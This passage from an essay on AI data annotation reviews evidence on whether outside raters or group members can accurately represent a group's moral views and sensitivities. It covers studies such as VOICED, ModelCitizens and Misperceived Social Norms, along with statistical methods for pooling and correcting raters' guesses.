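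| Raters | Their own views, compared with those of everyone outside the group | Their guesses about the other two groups (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.148 | 0.136 |
| Republicans | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| Independents | 0.178 | 0.173 |

The last column averages Pandita and colleagues' separate scores for each target group. Overall, raters' own views scored 0.160 and their guesses scored 0.155, so there was again no gain from asking individual raters to label on behalf of another group.

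Careless raters don't seem to explain this. Pandita and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 25 of 726 raters who agreed least with everyone else. The average rose to 0.202 for raters' own views and 0.194 for their guesses. Some increase was inevitable because they had removed people for disagreeing, but guesses still had no advantage.

The two analyses differ on who understands Republicans best. By the kappas for general comments, Democrats' guesses were slightly more accurate than Independents' (0.37 against 0.35). Pandita and colleagues found that Independents did better than Democrats, both when comparing each group's most popular answers (0.354 against 0.247) and when comparing individual raters (0.163 against 0.127).

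Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of comments. Pandita and colleagues pooled all the comments, including those about abortion and guns. On abortion, Independents' guesses about Republicans had a kappa of 0.15, while Democrats' had −0.01. Averaging the three kappas, weighted by the number of comments, gives about 0.20 for Independents and 0.18 for Democrats. This average is only approximate, but it shows how including the abortion comments can reverse the ranking.

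Two measures of accuracy can also rank the same groups of raters differently. Suppose all Republicans agree on how to label ten comments, and two groups of outsiders guess those labels. In the first group, 60% of people guess correctly on each comment. In the second, everyone is right on eight comments and wrong on the other two. By majority vote, the first group gets all ten comments right and the second gets eight. But individual guesses are right 60% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second. A developer who takes a majority vote before training should therefore prefer the first group, while one who trains a reward model on each rater's separate choices should prefer the second.

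Pandita and colleagues' advice to hire slightly more Independents rests on fairly weak evidence. They ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the results as exploratory. Independents' own views were also closer to other people's than either party's were, which could explain why they guessed others' views well even if they have no special ability to imagine how others feel. If so, a developer could benefit from Independents' own ratings without asking them to guess what others think.

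### Rating another person's conversation

Raters also stand in for strangers when they judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. In PRISM, participants scored the answers in their own conversations. For *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had outside raters score two answers to each of 100 PRISM prompts on the same scale from 1 to 100. About nine people read and rated each answer, and about nine others rated a spoken version. On average, the outside raters scored the written answers only 0.41 points higher than the original participants had, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.82).

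This result is only weak evidence that outsiders can replace the people who wrote the prompts when the judgments are moral, because of the material Broukhim and colleagues used. They designed the experiment to compare text with speech, and used only the conversations in which PRISM participants could talk about anything, excluding those about values or controversial subjects. They then removed content that raters might find offensive, discriminatory or distressing. All the outside raters came from a US pool, and they gave their own preferences instead of trying to predict the original participant's.

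Two groups can also have similar averages while disagreeing completely, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of swapped percentages. If outsiders swapped a participant's scores for two answers, the average would stay the same, but a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to favour the wrong answer. Broukhim and colleagues found a similar pattern between two panels of outsiders, one that read the answers and one that listened to them. There was no consistent shift in preferences between the panels, yet they preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts. To learn whether outsiders can represent PRISM participants, researchers would need to compare the preferred answers prompt by prompt and include the controversial conversations.

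### Posts about minorities

Most Americans know more about Democrats and Republicans than about many minorities. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. Each post received three ratings from members of the group it concerned and three from outsiders. The 828 raters, who all lived in the United States, rated whether a post would be toxic to the group on a scale from 1 to 5. The outsiders' ratings were therefore vicarious, and members were speaking for their group as well as for themselves.

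Members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. If both had called 40% of the posts toxic, the overall share in the dataset, kappa would be about 0.43, similar to the better results in VOICED. Outsiders mostly erred by seeing harm in posts that members considered harmless, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive to offence against some of these groups and therefore overestimate it. American partisans in Lees and Cikara's experiments similarly overestimated how much the other side would dislike a proposal.

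On posts about Asian people, outsiders missed harm that members saw more often than they saw harm that members didn't. On posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of error were about equally common. A developer therefore can't fix outsiders' ratings by making them all a little more lenient, because that would help with posts about women but worsen the errors on posts about Asian people.

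To test whether more context helps outsiders understand a post, Suvarna and colleagues had a language model write an earlier comment and a reply for many of the posts. With this context, disagreement between members and outsiders fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. Real conversations might be more informative than these artificial comments.

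The posts were artificial too, because they came from a dataset of machine-generated statements about minorities. The 27.5% probably also overstates outsiders' errors, since even two panels of three group members would sometimes disagree. Suvarna and colleagues didn't ask outsiders how toxic they personally found the posts, so we can't tell whether outsiders tried to imagine a Muslim reader's reaction or reported their own.

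Outsiders' labels were still much better than none. Suvarna and colleagues trained a small language model on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 posts that members had labelled. Its answers matched the members' labels on 64.3% of the posts before this training, 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels and 75.2% after training on members' labels. The difference between the two trained versions is about 19 posts and could partly be due to chance.

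### Words that members use among themselves

Outsiders are likely to have the most trouble with language whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Members of some minorities have reclaimed slurs as a sign of pride or solidarity, so the same sentence can be friendly from a member and hostile from anyone else.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, separated the effect of a post's words from the effect of who wrote it. They made 109 templates from tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted different slurs into each. Six transgender and non-binary raters then judged whether each post was harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it was harmful if the author did not. One template stresses the importance of friendships between generations and uses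 a slur for the friends. A rater who judges it mainly by that word will probably call it harmful, while one who recognises the author as a member of the group will see affection.

Dorn and colleagues gave the posts to five language models, which did worst on posts that showed signs of being written by a group member. On these posts, their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases into a number from 0 to 1, were no higher than 0.24. The models tended to call harmless posts harmful, the same kind of error human outsiders most often made about LGBTQ+ people in *ModelCitizens*.

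Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, extended this approach to Black people and women. They asked 21 people to label posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Raters again considered both a member and an outsider as the author, and said whether they would report the post as hate speech. For two of the three slurs, scores from Perspective API, an automatic tool for detecting toxic comments, were closer to the labels for an outside author, so the tool in effect scored members' posts as if outsiders had written them. The small sample came from networks of AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim their results apply to whole communities.

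Neither study included human raters from outside the communities, so they offer only indirect evidence of how such raters would do. But they identify information a rater needs and often lacks. Suppose a gay man uses a reclaimed slur to describe himself when asking a chatbot for dating advice. One answer gives the advice, and another begins by objecting to the word. A rater who takes the word as abuse may choose the second answer, believing she is protecting gay people. Telling her who wrote the prompt might prevent this mistake. It wouldn't settle every case, because community members who labelled the same post for Chance and colleagues often disagreed even when they knew which author to imagine.

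## Whether members represent their own group

Asking members for their own views avoids many of the errors that outsiders make about a group. But a developer can ask only some members, and those members may disagree with one another or be wrong about what the rest of the group thinks.

### Disagreement inside groups

Pandita and colleagues also used raters' own views in VOICED to compare how much people agreed with their own party and with everyone else. Like kappa, both of their measures correct for chance. Democrats and Independents each agreed slightly more with their own group than with everyone else. Republicans agreed slightly less with one another (0.139) than with everyone else (0.154), though this result was not statistically significant. A developer trying to predict whether a Republican would find a comment offensive would have learned about as much from a Democrat or an Independent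 as from another Republican.

One comment cursed Democrats and joked that officials would soon count abortions as COVID deaths. All the Independents who rated it found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, so the group it attacked was the most divided. Pandita and colleagues chose this comment as an illustration, and each percentage comes from a handful of raters.

Pandita and colleagues found the same pattern among Republicans in a second dataset, 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Republicans' agreement score was 0.185 with one another and 0.237 with everyone else. They then removed the 17 of 803 raters who agreed least with others. Twelve of the 17 were Republicans, and without them Republicans agreed more with one another (0.307) than with outsiders (0.275). Those 12 may have been careless, or sincere Republicans with unusual opinions. Agreement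 scores can't show which, so a developer that removes raters for disagreeing too much may be removing a group's dissenters.

The results for Democratic women are just as fragile. When Pandita and colleagues compared each group's most popular answer with everyone else's, Democratic women scored only 0.085, against 0.321 for all Democrats and 0.410 for all women. Part of the drop comes from small numbers, since only about three Democratic women rated a typical comment, and randomly chosen groups of that size typically scored 0.274. In comparisons of individual raters, Democratic women agreed with other people slightly more (0.161) than Democrats (0.148) or women (0.150) did.

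Pandita and colleagues suggest that developers recruit more Democratic women than Democratic men because the women's answers vary more. This advice also depends on a few people. Removing the raters who agreed least with others took out at most eight of the 118 Democratic women, but it raised agreement within that group from 0.167 to 0.305, the highest of any group.

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that individuals think as their group does on average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that adding raters' demographic groups to a model that already learns from individual raters' labels of toxic content did not significantly improve its predictions.

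### How many members to ask

Suppose 70% of a group would choose answer A in the dementia case and 30% answer B. A developer asks a few members at random and records the answer most of them choose.

| Members asked | Chance that most choose B | Chance that nobody chooses B | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 46 points |
| 3 | 22% | 34% | 26 points |
| 5 | 16% | 17% | 20 points |
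| 15 | 5% | 0.5% | 12 points |
| 81 | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% | 5 points |

Five members get the majority's verdict right about five times in six. They are much less useful for showing how divided the group is, since there is a 17% chance that all five choose A and the group looks unanimous. Estimating the 70% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 81 people. If the developer wants equally good estimates for men and women separately, it needs roughly 160 people, and if it also wants them for three age bands within each sex, it needs nearly 500.

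Developers usually ask far fewer people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, report that three to five ratings per item is common. They simulated comparisons between a model that matched human raters perfectly and one with some of its answers changed at random. When the comparison depended on the full spread of human answers, the cheapest designs that reliably identified the better model used 40 to 100 raters per item in two of the three datasets and one to 40 in the third. The study aimed to compare models rather than represent groups, but a developer who wants to know how a group is divided also needs the full spread of answers.

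The simulations also show why a developer shouldn't treat each rating as if it came from a different person. Twenty ratings from one member of a group provide much less information about the group than one rating from each of twenty members. When the simulation accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, one of the tests needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

### Members can be wrong about their own group

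Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group share a mistaken belief about what most of their own group privately thinks. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied it by inviting 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously, on their phones, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then guessed how many of the others had said yes. The man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

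Overall, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the others agreed, and 72% of the men guessed too low. Supporters' average guess was 64%, and opponents' was 46%. The men's guesses thus leaned towards their own opinions, as false consensus would predict, but even supporters greatly underestimated how common their view was.

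The men might have been hiding their real views, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in an online survey of about 1,500 married men across the country. Of those who answered the question directly, 82% agreed with the statement about women's work. Other participants saw a list of statements and reported only how many they supported. Only some lists included the statement about women's work, so the researchers could estimate support for it from the difference in average counts without learning any individual's answer. This method put support at 80%, so the men seem to have answered honestly about their own views. Yet 92% of participants who guessed other men's answers guessed too low.

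A likely reason is that the men seldom talked about it. In a further survey, men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives were nearly right about other men's views, while those who rarely did were far off. The men also couldn't have learned much from watching what others did, since only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife who worked outside the home.

Members' errors may also differ between closely related questions. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey in Riyadh, which again found that male and female students underestimated support for women's employment. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family, which are closer to the conflicts a rater might have to judge.

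Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* is an interview about a survey that found a similar error. The researchers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in their country would. Overall, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. The average guess was too low in every country.

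Misjudging the climate question would be worse for a developer than misjudging the question in the Riyadh sessions. The average guess in Riyadh was too low but still above half, so many members asked for the group's verdict would have correctly said that most men agreed. On climate, the average guess was below half when the true figure was above it. The same happened in Riyadh three to five months after the sessions, when men who hadn't learned the true figures guessed on average that only 44% of people in their neighbourhood would support women working outside the home.

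The climate result is harder to interpret, because saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying. People may have guessed what others would actually pay rather than what they would tell an interviewer, so some of their apparent pessimism may be accurate. In a separate American sample, people who said they would contribute gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't. This suggests that the answers are related to behavior, but it doesn't show that 69% of people would pay. The Riyadh study avoids most of this problem, because the men had to guess how others had answered.

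So members can report their own views accurately and still misjudge their group's. If a developer asks a member what people in her community would prefer, instead of what she prefers, she may be as wrong as the Saudi men were about their neighbours, or as American liberals and conservatives were about their own side. The members' labels in *ModelCitizens* may also contain some of this error, because the question was about harm to the group. Mansbridge's argument for representation by members is stronger when they voice their own reactions, as Moseley-Braun did, than when they report what they believe the rest of the group thinks.

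### Who gets into the room

A group member recruited by a developer may report her own view accurately and still not be typical of the group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a conversation with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered him a story because he is Black and she didn't know what that was like. But Táíwò was a university professor and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

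Táíwò accepts the basic claim of standpoint theory but objects to a rule of deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present. People reach newsrooms, universities and conferences by passing through filters, as he did himself. His parents entered the United States under immigration rules that favoured skilled workers, and their income and education helped him get into advanced classes at school and then university. He contrasts the roughly 112,000 Nigerian Americans who have advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. People who get through such filters tend to differ from the rest of their group in the ways that got them through. If others then defer to them, the group's most advantaged members end up controlling its agenda, which Táíwò calls "elite capture".

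Táíwò is writing about activists and academics, who are more elite than paid raters, but rating work also selects people through requirements such as internet access, fluent English and a willingness to read unpleasant material for a few dollars. Suppose 70% of a religious community is devout, and 80% of its devout members prefer answer A, compared with 20% of the others, so that 62% of the whole community prefers A. If the less devout are four times as likely to sign up for online work, they will make up 63% of the raters, and only 42% of the raters will prefer A. Recruiting a thousand more people through the same site would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

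None of this favours outside raters, who pass through the same filters and usually know less about the group. Táíwò concedes that deferring to a member is often better than what happened before, and that the member may well know more than anyone else present. But he wants people to change who gets into the room instead of arguing over whom in it to defer to.

His example is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that the tap water was safe after the city changed its source in 2014. Residents who noticed the smell and colour worked with scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits, and helped prove that the water contained lead. A developer following this approach might go to people who will never join a rating site and let them help decide which questions to ask. The comparison is limited because a laboratory can test water for lead whoever collects the sample, while evidence about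 a group's moral priorities depends heavily on which members a developer asks.

### Minorities within minorities

Even an accurate account of what most members think can fail some of them. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) discusses research on "minorities within minorities", which criticises how cultural minorities can oppress their own less powerful members, such as women, children, LGBTQ+ people, and people of lower caste or low income.

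In the dementia case, suppose that 70% of a community prefers answer A, in which the siblings share the nights, but most of the sons' wives, who would do the nursing, are among the other 30%. A developer who records A as the community's preference has reported the majority view correctly, but the model will then recommend A to a daughter-in-law who asks for advice, with the apparent authority of her own community. A larger sample can't fix this, because the developer has to decide how much the preferences of the people who would do the nursing should count.

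The developer may also have difficulty hearing from those people. If it recruits through a mosque committee or a community association, the people who run the organisation will probably influence who takes part. A daughter-in-law may give a less honest answer if she thinks her relatives will see it, which is one reason to collect ratings as anonymously as Bursztyn and colleagues did.

People may stay in a community while rejecting some of its values. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* cites Leslie Green and Gurpreet Mahajan as critics of the idea that members are free to leave, so those who stay have in some sense accepted the community's values. That idea treats leaving a culture like switching shops. A woman who disagrees with her community about who should nurse the elderly may still share its faith and language, and may not want to lose her family. A developer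 who treats her as an outsider because she disagrees would be wrong about her and would make the community look more united than it is.

### What better sampling can fix

Selecting members at random can address some of these objections. The climate survey did this using phone numbers or addresses, and in many poorer countries interviewers visited people in person. It surveyed about 1,000 people in most countries. Random selection means the sample isn't limited to people who sign up, although some of those selected will still refuse to take part. Random surveys would be too expensive for every prompt, but a developer could run one occasionally to check whether its usual raters resemble the group.

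Such a check may show that the usual raters are good enough. Bursztyn and colleagues recruited many of their participants in Riyadh through a recruiter's database, through other participants and on the street, and accepted only men with some college education and access to a smartphone. Support for women working outside the home was 87% in this sample, 82% in their national online survey and 79% among men of the same age in the Arab Barometer, a nationally representative survey. Although the Arab Barometer figures are from 2010–2011, a large majority was in favour in all three samples. On a question that divides people more evenly, a difference of eight points could change which view has the majority.

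Random selection is hardest for the small groups that outsiders know least about. A national sample of 1,000 people includes only about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. If that group is split 70 to 30 on a question, an estimate from those 20 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. To find more members, the developer will probably need membership lists or community organisations, which leave out people with weaker ties to the group.

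Defenders of this position can also ask developers to report the spread of views, such as "70% prefer A and 30% prefer B", instead of a single verdict. Developers need each rater's separate answers to do this, but researchers often merge them into one label before releasing a dataset, as Pandita and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. Separate ratings preserve the dissent that raters recorded, even if a model later predicts those raters' answers poorly. However, they don't include the views of members who never took part or settle whose view should prevail when members disagree.

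### Who belongs to the group

To sample a group, someone has to decide who belongs to it. It is simplest to let people describe themselves, but this can leave out dissenters. UNSSC's *Diversity Within Minority Groups*, a United Nations training text, points out that individuals have the right not to identify with a minority, for example to avoid discrimination. Suppose a gay man from a conservative religious community no longer identifies with it in surveys. Even a random sample of people who do will miss him. Classifying him by his parents' religion would include him against his wishes.

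Many people also belong to several groups. Pandita and colleagues removed from their second dataset any raters who reported more than one political affiliation. This makes the parties easier to compare but excludes people who don't fit neatly into either. The researchers acknowledge that someone can agree with Republicans on social issues and with liberals on economic ones.

A single label can hide differences between subgroups. In VOICED, Republican women agreed with one another (0.170) more than with everyone else (0.118), while Republican men agreed with one another less (0.108) than with everyone else (0.150). These are exploratory results from small groups, but a developer who looked only at Republicans as a whole would have missed the difference. Dividing people by every combination of party, sex, age and religion would soon leave too few in each group, as the sampling calculation shows.

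A developer could instead count each person towards every group she belongs to. A Muslim immigrant woman would then contribute to the results for Muslims, immigrants and women. This works well for describing each group separately. But if the developer averages the three results to decide how a model should behave, her opinion counts three times, while a woman who is neither Muslim nor an immigrant has her opinion counted once.

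Which of a rater's characteristics matter also depends on the question. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, characteristics such as gender, race and politics influence ratings most on socially charged tasks and don't consistently explain differences on others. In the dementia case, having nursed a parent might matter more than a rater's religion or politics, but a developer would have to ask raters whether they have done so.

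## Whether instructions, feedback and pooled guesses correct the errors

A developer that already employs a team of raters may prefer to improve their guesses about other groups rather than recruit new people. The cheapest way to try this is to change the instructions, and the usual advice for understanding someone else is to imagine yourself in their position.

### Imagining another person's view

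In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told 336 online workers about tests in which people judge what someone else thinks or feels. About 68% of the workers expected people to do better on these tests if they tried to adopt the other person's perspective, and 16% expected them to do worse.

Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or trying to tell real smiles from fake ones. In most of the others, they predicted the tastes and opinions of their romantic partner or of someone they had just met. The researchers told some participants to imagine being the other person, and gave a comparison group no advice or let them use any strategy.

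In the first 15 experiments, participants given the instruction took longer and said they tried harder to see things from the other side, but they were no more accurate. Across all 25 experiments, they were slightly less accurate than participants not given it, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant given the instruction would outscore a randomly chosen one not given it about 44% of the time.

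The instruction did make people rely less on their own point of view in a test designed to measure this, but what they used instead was no more accurate on average. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their spouse agreed with them about everything. Eyal and colleagues told some participants in several of their own experiments to make this assumption, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Raters in VOICED, whose guesses about general comments were barely more accurate than their own views, also seem to have had difficulty finding something better than their own opinions to rely on.

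Earlier research made imagining look more useful than this. Eyal and colleagues think that is partly because researchers chose questions on which the two sides were known to disagree. On such questions, anything that makes people rely less on their own opinion makes their guesses more accurate, even if they learn nothing about the other side. A developer that tested its raters only on its most divisive prompts would make the same mistake.

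These experiments differ from rating work because participants made predictions about individuals, not groups, and few of the questions concerned morality. The comparison group also had to predict another person's view, so the experiments tested the effect of the extra instruction, not the effect of asking about someone else. As Eyal and colleagues point out, a reminder to consider other people might still lead someone to use knowledge she would otherwise have overlooked.

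### Asking instead of imagining

The last experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, compared imagining a partner's life with asking the partner questions. One partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements. Their partners answered in words, so these predictors still had to work out which number their partner would choose.

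| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Correlation with the partner's answers | Exact matches out of 20 | Exact matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
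| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking worked much better than imagining, but predictors' confidence, rated on a separate scale from 0 to 10, was about the same whatever they had done. Each group had only about 20 couples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the advantage of asking about every statement is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Predictors who asked about half the statements improved on that half, but on the rest they were no more accurate than people who hadn't asked anything. Eyal and colleagues had expected this, because the statements came from a survey designed to cover unrelated opinions. A rater who talks to members of a religious community about nursing elderly parents might well learn something about childcare too, but she probably won't learn much about blasphemy. And for any prompt she does ask about, the developer could have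 recorded the member's answer instead.

### Telling raters when they are wrong

Feedback is more likely to work than imagination because it gives raters new information. Payne and Catmur, writing for general readers, described a second experiment in which participants made better predictions about other people after learning whether their earlier ones were right. They concluded that learning what out-group members really think can change how people think about those members.

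The later research paper by Payne and colleagues, which apparently reports the same work, found a narrower effect. In one experiment, with 142 participants, some saw the correct answer after a number of their mistakes and then made predictions about different members of the same groups. They did no better than participants without feedback. In the other, with 90 participants, the feedback and the later predictions concerned the same individuals. Participants' predictions became more accurate, both about people who agreed with them and about people who didn't. Participants also became better at recognising which of their predictions about the out-group were likely to be right.

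A developer needs raters to apply what they learn about one member of a group to the others, which participants did not do. A rater who labels on behalf of elderly Catholics will never meet most of them, so learning that she was wrong about Maria is useful only if it improves her guesses about the rest. But the design may have made such learning unusually hard, because people in the "out-group" may have had little in common beyond disagreeing with the participant about one statement. Members of a real religious community share more, so feedback about some of them could be a better guide to the others.

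After each practice item, feedback could also show raters what most members of the group had chosen, rather than what an individual had chosen. Payne and colleagues didn't test this. They cite earlier research in which feedback improved people's judgments of another person's thoughts and feelings, but less than spending more time observing that person did.

### Giving raters the true figures

Instead of using practice items, a developer could tell raters what a survey of the group found. Economists have often tried this with other misperceptions. In the studies that Bursztyn and Yang reviewed, researchers typically asked people for an estimate, told them the correct figure and later asked again. Beliefs moved in the intended direction in every study but one, and people never overshot the truth. In about 40% of the studies, the average belief moved at least halfway towards the correct figure.

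Moving raters' guesses halfway to the truth would help, but it might not change their choices. Graham and colleagues' participants estimated conservatives' concern for Harm at 2.46 and for Authority at 3.41, when the real averages were 3.43 and 2.88. Halfway corrections would bring the guesses to 2.95 and 3.15, so raters would still believe that conservatives rank Authority above Harm. Both guesses would have to move about 63% of the way to the truth before the order was right.

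Stories may change beliefs more than statistics. Six of the studies used anecdotes, training or personal experience, such as living in a village where a woman led the council, and these produced three of the five largest effects. They worked especially well when researchers waited before measuring beliefs again. Bursztyn and Yang call this evidence inconclusive because the studies are few and differ in other ways. If the pattern holds, giving raters a group member's account of caring for her father might work better than giving them a table of percentages.

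Correcting people's beliefs doesn't always change what they do. Bursztyn and Yang compared studies by calculating persuasion rates, roughly the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who could still have changed it. About a third were above 10%, but nearly all of these came from studies that measured the outcome straight after giving the information. The rate was 23% in a study of beliefs about immigrants that measured the outcome immediately, and 0.4% in a study on Italian politicians that measured it more than a week later. The two studies also differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly the effect fades.

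Forgetting is a smaller problem for a developer than for these researchers, because a developer can keep the figures on the screen while raters work. It is harder to deal with people who accept a correction without changing their general opinion of a group. Bursztyn and Yang suggest that someone who learns that immigrants commit fewer crimes than she thought may decide instead that they take people's jobs. Similarly, a rater who accepts that conservatives care about suffering may still assume that they would want the exhausted mother to keep nursing her husband.

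### Paying for accuracy

Paying raters can make them more careful and candid, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. That would explain why payment made so little difference in Puryear and colleagues' survey and in the studies Bursztyn and Yang reviewed. Payne and colleagues told participants they might earn a bonus for getting more than 75% of their predictions right, but most predictions about the out-group were still wrong.

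To pay raters for accuracy, a developer also needs to know the right answers, so it has to collect some ratings from members of the group. It could instead pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this would reward shared stereotypes. In VOICED, Republicans and Independents made similar mistakes when guessing which abortion comments offend Democrats, and they would have earned a good bonus because their guesses matched.

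In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the question is whether you have ever lied to a relative with dementia. If 30% say yes and the typical prediction was 20%, the answer "yes" scores the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or 0.41, and "no" scores the logarithm of 0.70/0.80, or −0.13.

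This encourages honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has lied to her father will tend to think that such lies are more common than other people realise. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than people predict, so she expects the true answer to score best. Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions, each person maximises her expected score by answering honestly as long as everyone else does.

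The method could help a developer get honest first-person ratings from group members on stigmatized subjects. It does little for vicarious ratings, because the score doesn't depend on what the target group thinks. A rater who believes that conservatives don't care about suffering gets the best score by saying so.

### Averaging many guesses

Averaging is the classic remedy for poor individual guesses, and its effect is easy to calculate. Let T be the group's true average. Each rater's guess is T + b + e, where b is the error that raters share, called the bias, and e is her personal error. Personal errors average zero, have variance σ² and are independent of one another. The average of n guesses is then wrong by b plus the average of n personal errors. Squaring this and taking the expected value gives

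expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

The term that combines the two kinds of error disappears because personal errors average zero. Adding raters shrinks σ²/n but leaves b² unchanged.

For guesses about conservatives' concern for Harm, the bias is 0.97 points and the standard deviation is 1.11:

| Raters | Squared bias | Variance of the average | Bias as a share of squared error | Typical error, in scale points |
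|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 43% | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 88% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.98 |

Pooling the guesses of ten raters reduces the typical error by almost a third, but adding another 90 raters reduces it by only about 0.05 points more.

Majority votes can make errors more likely. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of labelling a pair of answers as the group would, a panel of 11 is right 75% of the time and a panel of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if a stereotype lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the panel of 11 is right only 25% of the time and the panel of 101 only 2% of the time. Individual raters would disagree often enough to warn the developer, while the large panel almost always returns the same wrong label.

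A developer could try to recruit raters whose biases cancel out. This could have worked for guesses about liberals' concern for harm and fairness, which liberals overestimated and moderates and conservatives slightly underestimated. But all three groups underestimated conservatives' concern, so no mixture of them could have removed that error. The developer needs to ask some members of the group being judged to know whether the raters' biases would cancel out.

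### When the minority knows better

Sometimes a few raters know the truth and recognise that most people don't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a rule for finding their answer. Raters again give their own answer and predict how others will answer, but the rule selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

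A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is the state's best-known city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, so they predict a large majority for "yes". If 35% say no when the average prediction was 25%, "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is the correct answer.

Now suppose 100 outside raters say whether most members of group G would choose answer A or B in the dementia case, and that the truth is B. Seventy say A and 30 say B. Those who say A expect 75% of raters to agree with them. What happens next depends on why the other 30 said B:

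- If they know G well and know that outsiders stereotype it, they might expect 85% of raters to say A. The average prediction for A is then 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 85 = 78%. Only 70% chose A, so the rule correctly selects B.
- If they are merely attributing their own opinion to G, they might expect raters to split evenly. The average prediction for A is then 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 50 = 67.5%. Because 70% chose A, the rule selects the wrong answer.

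The actual votes are identical in both cases. The rule can only bring out knowledge that some raters already have, so it fails if the whole team shares the stereotype. Members of G are the most likely to know both the truth and what outsiders get wrong. If the developer has to add them to the team for the rule to work, it could also ask them directly.

### Correcting the guesses with a few members' ratings

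A small set of ratings from a group's members can remove the bias that remains after averaging outsiders' guesses. Suppose a developer wants to know how often G would prefer the more traditional of two answers, across 10,000 pairs. Outside raters guess for every pair, and they predict that G would prefer the traditional answer in 60% of them. Members rate 200 randomly chosen pairs and prefer the traditional answer in 45% of them. The outsiders had guessed 62% for those same 200 pairs.

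The members' 45% is already an unbiased estimate. The guesses help by showing whether the 200 pairs were typical. The outsiders' figure was 2 points higher on these pairs than on all 10,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too many pairs in which the traditional answer is attractive. The developer can therefore subtract some fraction of the difference, λ:

estimate = 45 − λ × (62 − 60)

If λ is 0.4, the estimate is 44.2%. The outsiders guessed 17 points too high on the pairs that members rated, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because any constant error shifts the 62 and the 60 equally and cancels out in the subtraction.

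How much more precise this makes the estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between the guesses and the members' ratings from one pair to the next. Let n be the number of pairs that members rate, and let σ_Y and σ_F be the standard deviations of the members' ratings and of the guesses. If guesses are so plentiful that their overall average is practically exact, then

variance of the estimate = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²) / n

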